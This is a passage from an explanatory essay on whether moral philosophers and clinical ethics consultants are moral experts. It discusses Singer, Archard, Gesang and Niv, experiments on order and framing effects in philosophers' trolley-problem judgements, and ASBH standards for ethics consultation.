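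One powerful way philosophers can test premises is to show that they conflict. Singer argues that most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet don't condemn people who fail to save children abroad at a similar cost. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, at least one of these beliefs is false. But as Singer says, we can choose which belief to give up. Someone could consistently avoid his conclusion by deciding that it isn't wrong to leave the child in the pond, though few people would.

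One of Singer's stories illustrates how much depends on that choice. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, read Singer's article on famine relief in an ethics class, along with an objection by the philosopher John Arthur. Arthur argued that if we must give whenever we would lose nothing of comparable importance, we might have to give away our spare organs. He thought we are clearly not always obliged to do this, so something must be wrong with the principle. Another student said that people need both kidneys to live. Croy knew that this was false, and that losing one usually does little harm. He thought about it for the rest of the class and later gave a kidney to a stranger, which began a chain of donations that provided kidneys to four people. Arthur and Croy could agree about what Singer's principle implies, but Arthur took the implication as a reason to doubt the principle,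 while Croy took it as a reason to donate.

Singer tells the story to show that philosophy can change what people do, and in Croy's case it clearly did. To show that philosophy also made Croy's verdict more accurate, Singer would need to show that Croy was right to keep the principle.

Training may help in a different way, by making people less sure of themselves. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, says that people with strong views on abortion or euthanasia should be much more sceptical of their beliefs if they haven't studied the underlying metaphysics and moral theory (Oxford University Press, 2016). Lohmar likewise counts it as progress when someone moves from naive certainty to a more moderate opinion. An ethicist who recognises which cases are doubtful could prevent some bad decisions, even if they reach the right verdict no more often than other people. The surgeon might,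 for example, wait before doing something irreversible.

### Common sense as a starting point

In a well-known objection to treating philosophers as moral experts, the philosopher David Archard argued in 2011 that even a developed moral theory ultimately rests on common-sense morality, the basic moral rules that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers may develop these rules more fully than anyone else. But if common sense supplies their foundations, Mintz-Woo explains, they can hardly claim a kind of moral judgement that the public lacks. According to Lohmar, however, Archard denies that either moral disagreement or doubts about the objectivity of morality gives us a strong argument against moral experts.

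The way philosophers work offers some evidence for Archard's premise. Daily Nous' *Three Observations About Moral Philosophy Today* says that moral philosophers seem highly confident in common-sense morality and often treat judgements that match common intuitions as fixed points. Joshua Greene, now a psychologist at Harvard, once gave Singer an example from his undergraduate years there. The professor who assigned Singer's article on famine told the class, in effect, that it clearly couldn't be right but that it would be interesting to find out where Singer went wrong.

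In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, Gordon (2014) rejects the argument from common sense. According to *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, he and Singer are among the very few who have argued that philosophers' ethical judgements are more likely to be true than other people's.

The formula suggests one reason to side with Gordon. Suppose Archard is right and Ruth's premises are exactly as good as everyone else's. If those premises favour the right verdict 70% of the time and Ruth reasons better than most people, she will still be right more often, in 68% of cases compared with their 62%. So sharing the same premises doesn't make the public as reliable as philosophers, unless the premises are no better than a guess or philosophers reason no better than other people.

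Archard's defenders could answer that ordinary people seldom reason from premises. Daniel, the surgical nurse, reaches his verdict about the man with gangrene by seeing that the man knows what he is turning down, not by deriving it from a principle about competent refusals. If common sense includes such verdicts and philosophers test their theories against them, a theory that contradicts Daniel's verdict looks bad, and Ruth could hardly correct that verdict, though she could explain it.

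This answer is too strong, though, because common-sense beliefs conflict with each other, as those about the pond and the distant children do. Someone who notices the conflict and thinks carefully about which belief to give up may improve on common sense while relying only on common-sense beliefs. But she has to give up the right one, and Archard could insist that philosophers are no better than other people at choosing it.

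### Between yes and no

In *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?* (2010), Bernward Gesang holds that a moral expert's judgements must be correct with high probability, and for the right reasons. He thinks that whether anyone meets this standard depends on how moral judgements are justified, and he considers two accounts of that justification.

On the first account, deductivism, we justify a verdict by deducing it from a general principle. Philosophers are good at deduction, but they also need the right principle, so *p* matters a great deal on this account. On the second, the coherence theory, we justify a judgement by how well it fits our other beliefs. Philosophers are well placed here too, since they know many principles and are quick to notice conflicts between them. Gesang holds that both accounts give some support to the idea that there are moral experts. He prefers a version of the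 coherence theory, which leads him to accept that idea only with qualifications.

A coherent set of beliefs can still be false. Someone who thinks that animals' pain doesn't matter can remove every inconsistency from his views about farming and end up further from the truth than a farmer who feels guilty and can't say why. A defender of the coherence theory will reply that this person's views would also have to fit his intuitions about suffering and everything he knows about animals. That requirement makes such a case less likely but doesn't rule it out. Gesang's term "semi-expert" seems about right for a person who has made her beliefs more coherent but can't be sure that she started with good ones.

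Christopher Cowley rejects even a qualified yes. In *A new rejection of moral expertise* (2005), he criticises both people who take science as the model of all expertise and those who say that ethics has its own kind of expertise based on good justification. He thinks both neglect the most distinctive feature of ethics, that it is "personal in a very specific way", though he denies that this leads to relativism. In a later reply to Gesang, he allows that a philosopher may be useful on an ethics committee as a concerned and educated citizen. He is more interested in wisdom than in expertise, and suspects that studying philosophy may even make wisdom harder to acquire.

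Cowley's first point is strongest where a decision belongs to one person. The man with gangrene has to decide whether he wants to live without his leg, and knowing ethical theory doesn't entitle Ruth to answer for him. But the surgeon has to decide whether he may operate against the man's will, and he can't settle that by asking what sort of life he would want for himself. If he gets it wrong, he wrongs another person, so it makes sense for him to want advice from someone more likely to be right.

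His suspicion about wisdom is harder to dismiss, because the training could affect *p* and *r* in opposite directions. Suppose that before studying philosophy, Ruth had good premises 70% of the time and reasoned well 80% of the time, so that she was right 62% of the time. Her studies raise *r* to 0.95 but also give her a fondness for neat theories, which lowers *p* to 0.6. She now argues far better but is right only 59% of the time, so the surgeon would do slightly worse by following her advice than he would have before her studies. Cowley hasn't shown that philosophy does this to people, but the fact that philosophers argue well doesn't rule it out.

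### Can someone understand better without judging better?

Niv, by contrast, argues in *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) that if philosophers understand moral problems better than other people, then all things being equal they must also be better at judging what is right. Niv describes the dominant view as accepting that philosophers have this better understanding but denying that they are better judges, and considers it inconsistent.

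The argument has some force. It would be strange to say that one doctor understands kidney disease much better than another but is no more likely to know what is wrong with a patient's kidneys. If her diagnoses were no better, we would begin to question her understanding.

Whether the same holds in ethics depends on what "understanding" includes. If it means expertise in ethical theory, which most sceptics grant to philosophers, then "all things being equal" means that we compare people with equally good premises. The person who understands more will then judge better only if those premises are more reliable than a guess. With *p* at 0.4 and two possible verdicts, she will judge worse. If understanding a moral problem instead includes seeing which considerations really matter, Niv's conclusion follows almost by definition, but a sceptic can deny that philosophers have this kind of understanding.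 The comparison with medicine seems natural because the doctor's understanding includes true beliefs about how kidneys work.

Niv's second criticism, which avoids this problem, is that philosophers tend to ask whether they are moral experts as if the answer had to be the same everywhere. Drawing on psychological research about expertise, Niv proposes asking under which conditions philosophers succeed in using their expertise, offers some hypotheses, and calls for more empirical research. The condition about premises is a natural candidate. Ruth might judge better than most people when a dispute results from a confusion or a missed implication, but no better when it is about how much a stranger's suffering should count.

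### What philosophers believe about themselves

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, by Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, presents the survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries that Bina and colleagues cite. The vast majority thought that philosophical training and experience help people to acquire moral expertise. As we have seen, almost half credited philosophers with both better judgement and better analysis, and most of the rest with better analysis only. If the reported shares are of the whole sample, little more than a tenth of respondents chose better judgement alone, neither, or any other answer.

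So scepticism about philosophers' verdicts is much less common in the profession than recent writing on moral expertise suggests. Like Niv, respondents also tended to think that analysis and judgement go together.

Philosophers' belief that they have good moral judgement is weak evidence that they do. A survey of opinion supports a claim only if people would have answered differently had the claim been false. Philosophers who reasoned well from bad premises would find their own conclusions well supported, and would probably still report good judgement. Checking each other's arguments gives them evidence about their reasoning (*r*) but very little about their premises (*p*). They also have an interest in the answer. Moral philosophers and philosophers who advise public bodies rated philosophers' moral judgement more highly than other philosophers did. Leiter Reports' *An empirical study of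 philosophers' views about "moral expertise"* (2021) called this finding "rather self-serving". But people might also choose moral philosophy because they already think it improves judgement, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's answer were self-serving.

Doubts about moral expertise may have equally poor origins. *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), by the same researchers, combined their survey with data on how strongly different societies support liberal-democratic values, and found that philosophers were more sceptical of moral expertise where support was stronger. The researchers suggest that some philosophers reason from what they would like to be true. They may think that if moral experts existed, perhaps other citizens ought to defer to them, which seems undemocratic, so there must be no moral experts. This conclusion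 does not follow, because a country could give each citizen one vote even if some citizens knew better than most what is right.

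## Can anyone test whether ethicists' verdicts are better?

We have assumed so far that Daniel, the surgical nurse, is usually right about what the staff ought to do. A hospital that wanted to rely on him would have to check whether he is. When two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can show who is right. Schuster and Kilov (2025) use this example in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* to explain a point they credit to the philosopher McGrath. Independent verification or a consensus among experts can often settle disputes in other fields, but there are many moral disputes that neither can settle.

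An **independent check** is a way to find out whether a verdict is correct without relying on the judgement being tested. Suppose the surgeon amputates the leg of the man with gangrene against his will, and a year later the man is glad to be alive. Ruth, the moral philosopher, could still reply that his gratitude doesn't make it right to have overruled him. Her colleague, who wanted the surgeon to operate, therefore couldn't use that gratitude to confirm his verdict as a doctor uses a biopsy to confirm a diagnosis. The outcome can correct a factual prediction, such as that the man would never adapt to losing a leg, but not a mistake about how much that prediction should have counted. Professional norms are a partial substitute for an independent check, although a profession can settle on a mistaken norm.

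Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) note in *Moral intuitions* that there is no generally accepted way to assess whether moral claims are true, and that most of the methods philosophers find attractive appeal to moral intuitions, which are immediate moral judgements that don't result from conscious reasoning. So if we doubt a philosopher's intuitions, we will probably end up checking them against other intuitions, either hers or our own.

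Cholbi raises a related problem, which Schuster and Kilov also discuss. Even if moral experts exist, it isn't clear how anyone could distinguish them from people who know less. The surgeon might choose the adviser who agrees with him most often. Suppose he faces a hundred yes-or-no cases and would get 60 right on his own. An adviser who is right in 90, and whose mistakes are unrelated to his, will agree with him in 58 cases: 54 in which both are right and 4 in which both are wrong. An adviser who shares all his prejudices will agree with him in all 100 but be right in only 60. If the surgeon chose by agreement, he would pick the less reliable adviser and believe he had chosen well.

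### Finding errors without knowing the answers

We can detect some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If ethicists split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at least 40% of them are wrong, whichever side is right.

Changing something irrelevant to the question can reveal more errors. Suppose researchers give a large group of ethicists two cases, A and B, in random order. Of those who read A first, 70% say the act in A is permitted, compared with 50% of those who read B first. Because the order was random, the two groups should be alike, so at least 20% of the ethicists would change their answer if they read the cases in the other order. Whether an act is permitted doesn't depend on when someone reads about it, so those ethicists would be wrong in one order or the other.

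A group that passes this test may still be badly wrong, because a bias can be consistent. A doctor who has believed since medical school that patients should do as they are told will condemn the man's refusal whatever the order or wording. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran some of the experiments described below, says in the comments on his blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that even if philosophers' answers became stable, they might not track the moral truth.

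Equal shifts also don't show that two groups are equally reliable. Imagine that 90% of philosophers give the right answer in one order and 70% in the other, while 40% and 20% of the public do. Both groups shift by 20 points, but the philosophers are much better judges. The test can show that training has failed to remove one source of error, but it can't show how often either group is right.

### The expertise defence

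Psychologists have found that the order and wording of cases affect ordinary people's moral intuitions. Some philosophers reply that this doesn't threaten their own work, because their training makes their intuitions more reliable. This reply, known as the **expertise defence**, often compares philosophy with other fields. Kirk Ludwig points out that nobody distrusts mathematicians because laypeople have poor intuitions about infinity. Timothy Williamson says that physicists needn't stop work to study their own experimental skill just because untrained students are bad at experiments.

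In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini defends the comparison against two objections from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg. The first is that beginners at chess or mathematics have vague intuitions or none about a difficult position or proof, whereas almost everyone reacts strongly and immediately to a hard moral case, which suggests that philosophers' intuitions don't come from their training. Rini grants that ethics may differ from chess and mathematics in this way. But she points out that laypeople also have ready opinions about how objects move, what is making them ill and whether a defendant is guilty, and we still regard physicists, doctors and judges as experts.

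Ryberg's second objection is that philosophers have no independent check on their intuitions. A chess player learns from losing, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counter-intuitive implication doesn't later discover that she was right to reject it, since her intuition was the reason for rejecting it. Rini replies that philosophers check an intuition by asking how well it fits with many other intuitions and principles, and adjust both. Rini also argues that if we demanded a check that makes no use of the ability in question, we would have to deny that piano tuners have expert hearing, because we can only check what we perceive against other things we perceive.

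I find the first reply less convincing than the second, because intuitions that share a bias will fit together well. The second does show that Ryberg asks for too much independence. But checks on experts are more independent in other fields than in ethics. An electronic tuner's reading can contradict a piano tuner's judgment, and a patient can die of a disease that all her doctors had ruled out. Rini suggests, correctly, that such checks may depend partly on theory, but they still regularly reveal experts' mistakes.

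Rini uses the comparison only to defend philosophers. If it succeeds, it shows that experiments on students don't discredit philosophers, but it doesn't show that philosophers' verdicts are better than students'. As she says, critics would do better to test philosophers directly.

### Testing philosophers

Several of these tests use the trolley problem, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. In the version called Push, someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, killing him. In Switch, someone can save the five by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. Most people think pushing the hiker is wrong, but many accept diverting the boxcar.

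Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of cases in different orders. Some pairs were about luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. Others compared doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest versus failing to offer him one.

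The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree. When Switch came first, 54% of philosophers gave Push and Switch the same score on a seven-point scale of moral goodness and badness. When Push came first, 73% did. Among the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a competence or specialisation in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who had just accepted flipping the switch didn't then accept the push.

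Whether the two acts are morally equal is a yes-or-no question, so at least 19 in 100 philosophers would get it wrong in one order or the other. The figure is approximate because someone can give two acts the same score while thinking one slightly worse.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. At the end, the researchers asked about the Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. This is the standard explanation for why Push might be worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of the luck cases worked in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers'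 skill lay in finding principles to justify verdicts they had reached for other reasons.

That would be an uncomfortable example of expertise in ethical theory without expertise in moral verdicts. These philosophers understood the doctrine well enough to see which verdicts it would support, while non-philosophers' answers about it didn't vary with the order in which they saw the cases. But this result is less secure than the result about the cases themselves.

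### A larger test, with time to think

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

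Those participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order affected them just as much. Across all participants, 24% gave Push and Switch the same score when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. On the seven-point scale, where higher means worse, the average score for Switch moved from 3.2 to 4.2, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a medium effect. Push moved by only 0.18.

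Philosophers did not shift significantly less than other academics, although the sample was large enough to reveal even a small difference. Philosophers who said they were familiar with such cases, were experts on them or already had stable opinions did no better. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% scored the pair equally in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. This doesn't show that specialists are worse, because the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

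The experiment also included a famous test of wording. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme will save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read that 600 people *will die* under the first programme, which is the same outcome. This case and a similar one about a nuclear accident together produced the largest effect in the study. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% chose it when they were described in terms of deaths. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

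We can't infer that at least 47 in 100 philosophers made a moral mistake. On average, both programmes save 200 people, so someone might reasonably think them equally good and let the wording break the tie. People may also have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". But Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever it appeared, and it had less effect on people who had already seen a case with the opposite wording.

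They did not reproduce their earlier finding about the Doctrine of Double Effect. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or its variant first. The new experiment had no luck cases, so it didn't retest the 70-to-28 gap, and too few philosophers were tested under conditions similar to the original for a fair comparison. Until someone repeats the original design, the claim that order changes philosophers' principles is doubtful.

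### Other biases

Tobia and colleagues tested whether it matters who is acting, using a case in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a visitor shoots the other. For some participants the visitor was "you", and for others it was a stranger called Jim. In a second experiment, they gave philosophers a version of Switch and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study.

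| Question | Philosophers: "you" | Philosophers: a stranger | Undergraduates: "you" | Undergraduates: a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor obliged to shoot one villager? | 36% yes | 9% yes | 19% yes | 53% yes |
| Is it permissible to flip the switch? | 89% yes | 64% yes | 65% yes | 90% yes |

Philosophers demanded more of themselves than of a stranger, or allowed themselves more, while undergraduates did the opposite. Perhaps philosophers trust their own motives more than a stranger's, but Tobia and colleagues reply that someone would have to show both that philosophers think their own motives are more trustworthy and that they are right.

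Only 62 philosophers answered the first question in these experiments, and 49 the second. The researchers met them at a conference, and they were philosophers of all kinds, not just ethicists. In a guest post for Daily Nous, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann say that their later, larger study suggests there is probably no such effect in either group.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five biases in a preregistered study. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version of the question and the fisherman being killed in the other. Across all five cases, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically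 significant.

In individual cases, philosophers showed a significant effect only in the one modelled on the disease problem, while laypeople also showed one in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann take this as a real advantage for philosophers in some cases. But finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. In the comments, Wiegmann also accepts that the shark result would not be significant if they corrected for multiple tests, though he would bet that it would replicate. Theirs appears to be the most recent direct test of this kind, so whether philosophers have a small advantage remains open.

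In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz tested whether expertise protects philosophers from a bias linked to personality. Extraversion predicted some of the philosophers' intuitions, as well as other people's. This is a reason to be cautious about philosophers' intuitions in general, but the study was about free will and didn't test verdicts about what anyone should do.

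### Are these the right intuitions to test?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the early experiments, including the 2012 study and the one by Tobia and colleagues, did not set philosophers and laypeople the same task. A layperson has to work out an answer to the trolley problem, while a philosopher who has taught it for years might remember hers, and a remembered answer shouldn't depend on the order of the questions. If the order did affect philosophers' answers, Rini thinks the experiments probably picked up fleeting or uncertain reactions rather than judgements those philosophers would rely on in their work.

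The 2015 experiment partly addresses her point, because philosophers who claimed stable opinions were affected too. But people may not know how stable their opinions are, and professors may be reluctant to admit that theirs waver. A more informative test would be to ask the same philosophers the same questions some months apart, and then compare those whose answers stayed the same with everyone else.

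Rini also separates two claims that defenders of philosophers might make, that philosophers have better intuitions than other people and that they make better use of the intuitions they have. John Rawls proposed in 1951 that moral theory should rest only on "considered judgments", which are confident, stable, attentive to the facts and about fairly easy cases that are likely to arise in ordinary life. Few people ever have to choose whether to push a hiker in front of a boxcar, so judgments about that case would not qualify. A philosopher whose first reactions were as unsteady as anyone's could still reach better conclusions by discarding the unsteady ones, and the results about individual cases don't rule this out. The 2012 result about the Doctrine of Double Effect is more troubling, because it suggests that philosophers sometimes build on their unsteady reactions, but it failed to replicate.

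These experiments don't cast doubt on philosophers' scholarship. Someone whose view of Switch depends on what she read a minute earlier may still know exactly what the Doctrine of Double Effect says and what the main objections to it are. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on a short test of mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students are better than schoolteachers, among others, at evaluating arguments and evidence. They say their results surprised them, and they are still inclined to think that order and wording wouldn't much sway people with enough expertise.

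An unsteady first reaction matters more in some jobs than in others. A philosopher writing about refusals of treatment has months to reconsider, and referees will object if she is careless. When the surgeon phones Ruth about the man with gangrene, he wants an answer that afternoon, and he may start by describing either the leg that could be saved or the man's refusal. Ruth could try describing the case to herself differently before she answers, but when Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to do that, it made no measurable difference.

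## Is expertise in medical ethics a different case?

If Ruth worked for the hospital as a clinical ethics consultant and the surgeon phoned about the man with gangrene, she should offer a full consultation rather than say what to do over the phone, and respond the same day if the case is urgent. A 2024 draft of *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* advises consultants to decline informal requests about a particular patient, because the caller may have left something out and other people may see the case differently. The draft is from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the largest professional body in the field in the United States.

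Agich (2009) reports in *The Issue of Expertise in Clinical Ethics* that only 1% of American hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, but more than 93% did by 1999. Ethics consultants deal with the same types of question repeatedly and have rules to go by. So if anyone is reliably right about what ought to be done, medical ethics is a good place to look for them.

### What a consultant has to know

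The draft lists nine areas of knowledge. Ruth could already teach one of them, moral theory, but most of the others would be new to her.

Ruth would have to learn how consent works in practice. A patient's refusal is normally decisive only if he has **decision-making capacity**, which means roughly that he can understand his condition and his options, reason about them and communicate a choice. Ruth knows why the refusal of a patient with capacity matters, but she doesn't know how a doctor tests whether a feverish man has it, or who is allowed to judge this under her state's law.

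If a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate decides for him and should apply three standards in order. The surrogate should first follow the patient's known wishes. If nobody knows them, or they don't fit the situation, the surrogate should use "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen given his values. If this is also impossible, the surrogate should choose whatever is in the patient's best interests.

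Ruth would also study professional guidelines, court rulings and precedent cases on topics such as feeding tubes and organ donation. She would need to know her own hospital's policies, and enough medicine to follow a patient's record. And she would have to learn to mediate, which includes noticing when a nurse is afraid to contradict a surgeon and finding out the concerns behind people's positions.

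One person doesn't have to master all of this. Most hospitals use small teams, and the draft calls for every member to have basic knowledge of every area and at least one to have advanced knowledge. It suggests one-week university courses, among other things, for learning the basics.

Agich compares two ways of knowing a piece of land. A skilled map reader can understand land he has never visited, while someone who has hunted on it for years knows details that no map shows, though perhaps only near the trails. Ruth's knowledge is like the map reader's and Daniel's is like the hunter's, and Agich thinks a consultant needs some of both. He also points out that most people who do this work have no formal education in ethics. He suggests that they manage because the policies, guidelines and laws they rely on already contain the relevant ethical concepts. A social worker who applies the hospital's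 policy on refusals is using ideas about autonomy that Ruth lectures on, even without having read about them.

### The man with gangrene again

We have been assuming that the man is clearly competent. In the original case from Watson and Guidry-Grimes, nobody is sure. His wife says he isn't in his right mind and really wants to live, but his son disagrees. The nurses are increasingly uncomfortable with letting him die of something treatable. The surgeon can't reach the senior doctor in charge, so he asks for a consultation.

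Ruth first replaces the surgeon's question, "Can I operate?", with questions she can work on. Does the man have capacity now? If he doesn't, who decides for him, and by what standard? She tells the man and his wife what a consultation involves and invites them to take part. She also leaves a message for the senior doctor, who may decline to take part but can't stop the consultation.

Then she gathers facts. She reads the record to find out what the doctors told the man, whether he refused before the infection got worse, and whether he ever wrote down his wishes. She asks the surgeon how long he can safely wait. She talks to the man, and then to his wife, his son and the nurses separately, since some of them may not speak freely in a group. She recommends that a doctor assess the man's capacity at once.

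If he has capacity, he may refuse, and neither his wife nor the surgeon can overrule him. Ruth would say that operating against his will is not acceptable. She would still check that he knows what life after an amputation is like, and that he isn't refusing because of something the staff could fix, such as a fear of pain.

If he lacks capacity, his wife will probably decide, because most American states put a spouse ahead of adult children. But she has to make the decision he would make, even if she would prefer another. If he refused the amputation several times while his mind was clear, knowing that he would probably die, those refusals show what he wants. If he only once said that he would hate to use a wheelchair, his wishes are much less certain. His wife's belief that he wants to live is evidence too, so Ruth should ask her what he said to give her that impression.

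Ruth might then bring everyone together and let each person speak without interruption. If they still can't agree, they may be able to use a hospital procedure for resolving disputes or, as a last resort, ask a court to decide, though the infection may not leave time for either. Finally, Ruth records in the man's notes what the question was, who has the authority to decide, which options are acceptable and why, and what she recommends.

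She has used a good deal of judgement, especially in interpreting the man's earlier remarks. But she has never had to ask whether a competent refusal *should* be binding, because the standards had already settled that.

### Moral truth and professional consensus

Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, distinguishes two things that "ethical" might mean in a hospital. What he calls Real Ethics aims at moral truth, so it asks what is right whatever anyone happens to think. Conventional Ethics aims at conformity with the norms on which bioethicists, health professionals, the law and society have settled. He gives ten examples of such norms, including these four:

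- Patients with capacity may refuse any treatment for any reason, provided that their refusal doesn't put others at risk.
- If doctors may withhold a treatment, they may also withdraw it, all else being equal.
- Doctors need not provide futile or inappropriate treatment, even if the patient or family asks for it.
- Health workers may refuse to carry out interventions that they believe are immoral.

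Each of these has critics. Ruth could spend a term on the second, the equivalence thesis from the case of Mr W and his ventilator, but as a consultant she would treat it as settled. Shea argues that most of the field works this way. A conventional norm may also be morally true, as the rule against turning patients away because of their race surely is. But a consultant who follows convention applies the rule because the profession has adopted it.

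ASBH's measure of success supports his reading. The draft suggests judging consultations partly by their "ethicality", which it defines as the degree to which clinical practices "conform to established ethical standards". Shea quotes a very similar definition from the 2011 edition. Neither definition requires the standards to be correct. The draft says that no tools for assessing ethicality are widely available, so many services show their finished cases to the hospital's ethics committee, a method it describes as subjective.

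The philosopher David Adams, whom Shea quotes, objects to calling the content of guidelines, law and policy "ethics knowledge". He thinks a consultant who collects this content is "more an expert about what is *said* to be moral" than about how to reason about what is moral.

ASBH now sells the finished third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, whose wording may differ from the draft's. The society presents it as a shared benchmark that helps people recognise ethics consultation as "skilled, accountable practice rather than opinion-based support".

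Consultants can also take a certification examination. According to the draft, it is a multiple-choice test that covers the core knowledge described above and the knowledge behind consultants' skills, but doesn't directly assess the skills themselves. A multiple-choice test needs answers that examiners can agree on. A Catholic examiner and a secular one could easily agree on the content of a guideline about abortion, but they would probably never agree on whether abortion is wrong.

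This makes expertise in medical ethics much easier to show than expertise in moral verdicts generally. If Ruth says the surgeon must not operate on a competent man against his will, another consultant can check her answer against the law and the hospital's policy, even if he thinks saving a life should come first. But he can only confirm this way that her answer matches those standards.

How much this tells us about whether she is right depends on how good the standards are. The earlier formula for premises and reasoning works here, with the standards in place of the premises. Suppose that each case has two possible verdicts and the standards support the right one 90% of the time. Suppose also that a consultant's verdicts match the standards in 95% of cases and a layperson's in 70%, and that each departs from the standards as often when the standards are right as when they are wrong. The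 consultant will be right in 86% of cases and the layperson in 66%. If the standards supported the right verdict only 40% of the time, the consultant would be right in 41% of cases and the layperson in 46%.

So someone who knows good standards well has domain-specific expertise in moral verdicts. We have some reason to think that many medical standards are good, since doctors, patients, lawyers and philosophers have argued over them for decades. But passing the examination or scoring high for ethicality can't show that they are.

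### Telling patients about mistakes

The 2011 edition illustrated ethicality with a patient who had suffered serious harm from a medical error. Under a standard it called "relatively newly established", doctors should tell such patients what had happened. The 2024 draft treats telling the patient as just one of several examples of following established standards. It also gives an example of an "egregious" violation, which is refusing to report a serious error so that the patient misses the care she needs.

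Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug, which permanently damages her kidneys. The patient assumes that her illness caused the damage. Her doctors ask an ethics consultant whether they have to tell her about the error, and today the consultant would say yes. Before disclosing such errors became standard, a consultant who knew the guidelines just as well might have found no settled duty to tell her and advised the doctors to use their discretion.

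Both consultants would have reported the standards of their time accurately. But it is hard to believe that the patient's right to know what had happened to her kidneys depended on the year. If her doctors always owed her the truth, the earlier consultant gave bad advice, and knowing the standards better would not have improved that advice.

A new standard might change the moral facts. Once patients expect hospitals to admit mistakes, silence misleads them more than it used to, which could make disclosure more important. But even before the new standard, the patient in our example believed something false about her kidneys, and her doctors knew it.

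People who want to change a standard have to argue that it is mistaken, which they can't do by citing it. Ruth's philosophical training would help her make that argument more than her knowledge of hospital policy would, but that training wouldn't guarantee that she chose the right standards to attack.

Standards also differ between hospitals at any one time. The draft says consultants in religious hospitals should work in line with the relevant doctrine, such as the directives for Catholic health care. If Ruth moved from a secular hospital to a Catholic one, she might have to give different advice about the same woman's request for sterilisation.

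### Should consultants recommend anything?

Gasparetto and colleagues describe a long disagreement between "soft" and "hard" models of consultation. On a soft model, the consultant helps people understand each other and reach agreement. On a hard model, she recommends the ethically best course, much as a kidney specialist might recommend dialysis.

ASBH has changed its position more than once. Gasparetto and colleagues report that the 1998 edition allowed consultants to give a personal moral opinion if they justified it and labelled it as their own. The 2011 edition treated it as authoritarian to recommend one course of action when several were ethically justified. The 2024 draft says that recommendations are often helpful, but that most concern process, such as trying to contact a patient's daughter. It also says that consultants should advise against unethical options and explain when only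 one option is acceptable. If several are acceptable, they should be careful about recommending one and should not impose their own values.

The bioethicist Evan DeRenzo took a stricter view in 1994. Shea quotes her as calling "moral expert" a "repugnant oxymoron" and saying that the idea of a "most ethically justifiable solution" insults the citizens of a pluralistic society. She thought consultants should identify the range of permissible choices and then help people choose among them.

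Shea replies that this is inconsistent, because people disagree about which choices are permissible just as they disagree about which is best. He is right that saying what is permissible requires a moral judgement. When Ruth rules out operating on a competent man against his will, she makes a moral judgement, even if she recommends nothing further.

Gasparetto and colleagues think that consultants should make recommendations, but that everyone should understand these as advice rather than decisions, so the surgeon can still disagree. They think a consultant shares the doctors' responsibility for the patient's good, so she shouldn't be indifferent to the outcome, and she may give her own moral opinion if she makes clear that it is hers. This view partly answers the charge of authoritarianism, although a frightened family may find it hard to ignore the hospital's ethicist. The view doesn't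 show that a consultant's advice is likely to be right.

Clinical ethics consultants seem torn about whether they are experts. Haltaufderheide, Gather and colleagues (2021), in *Types of Ethical Problems and Expertise in Clinical Ethics Consultation in Psychiatry*, interviewed 13 people who worked in German psychiatric hospitals and observed four consultations. Members of the ethics services denied that their judgements had expert status, yet they felt responsible for providing the guidance staff sought. Staff tended to want clear recommendations from someone who could judge better than other people. Only four of the interviewees belonged to an ethics service, so the study doesn't show how common this tension is.

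### Is consensus enough?

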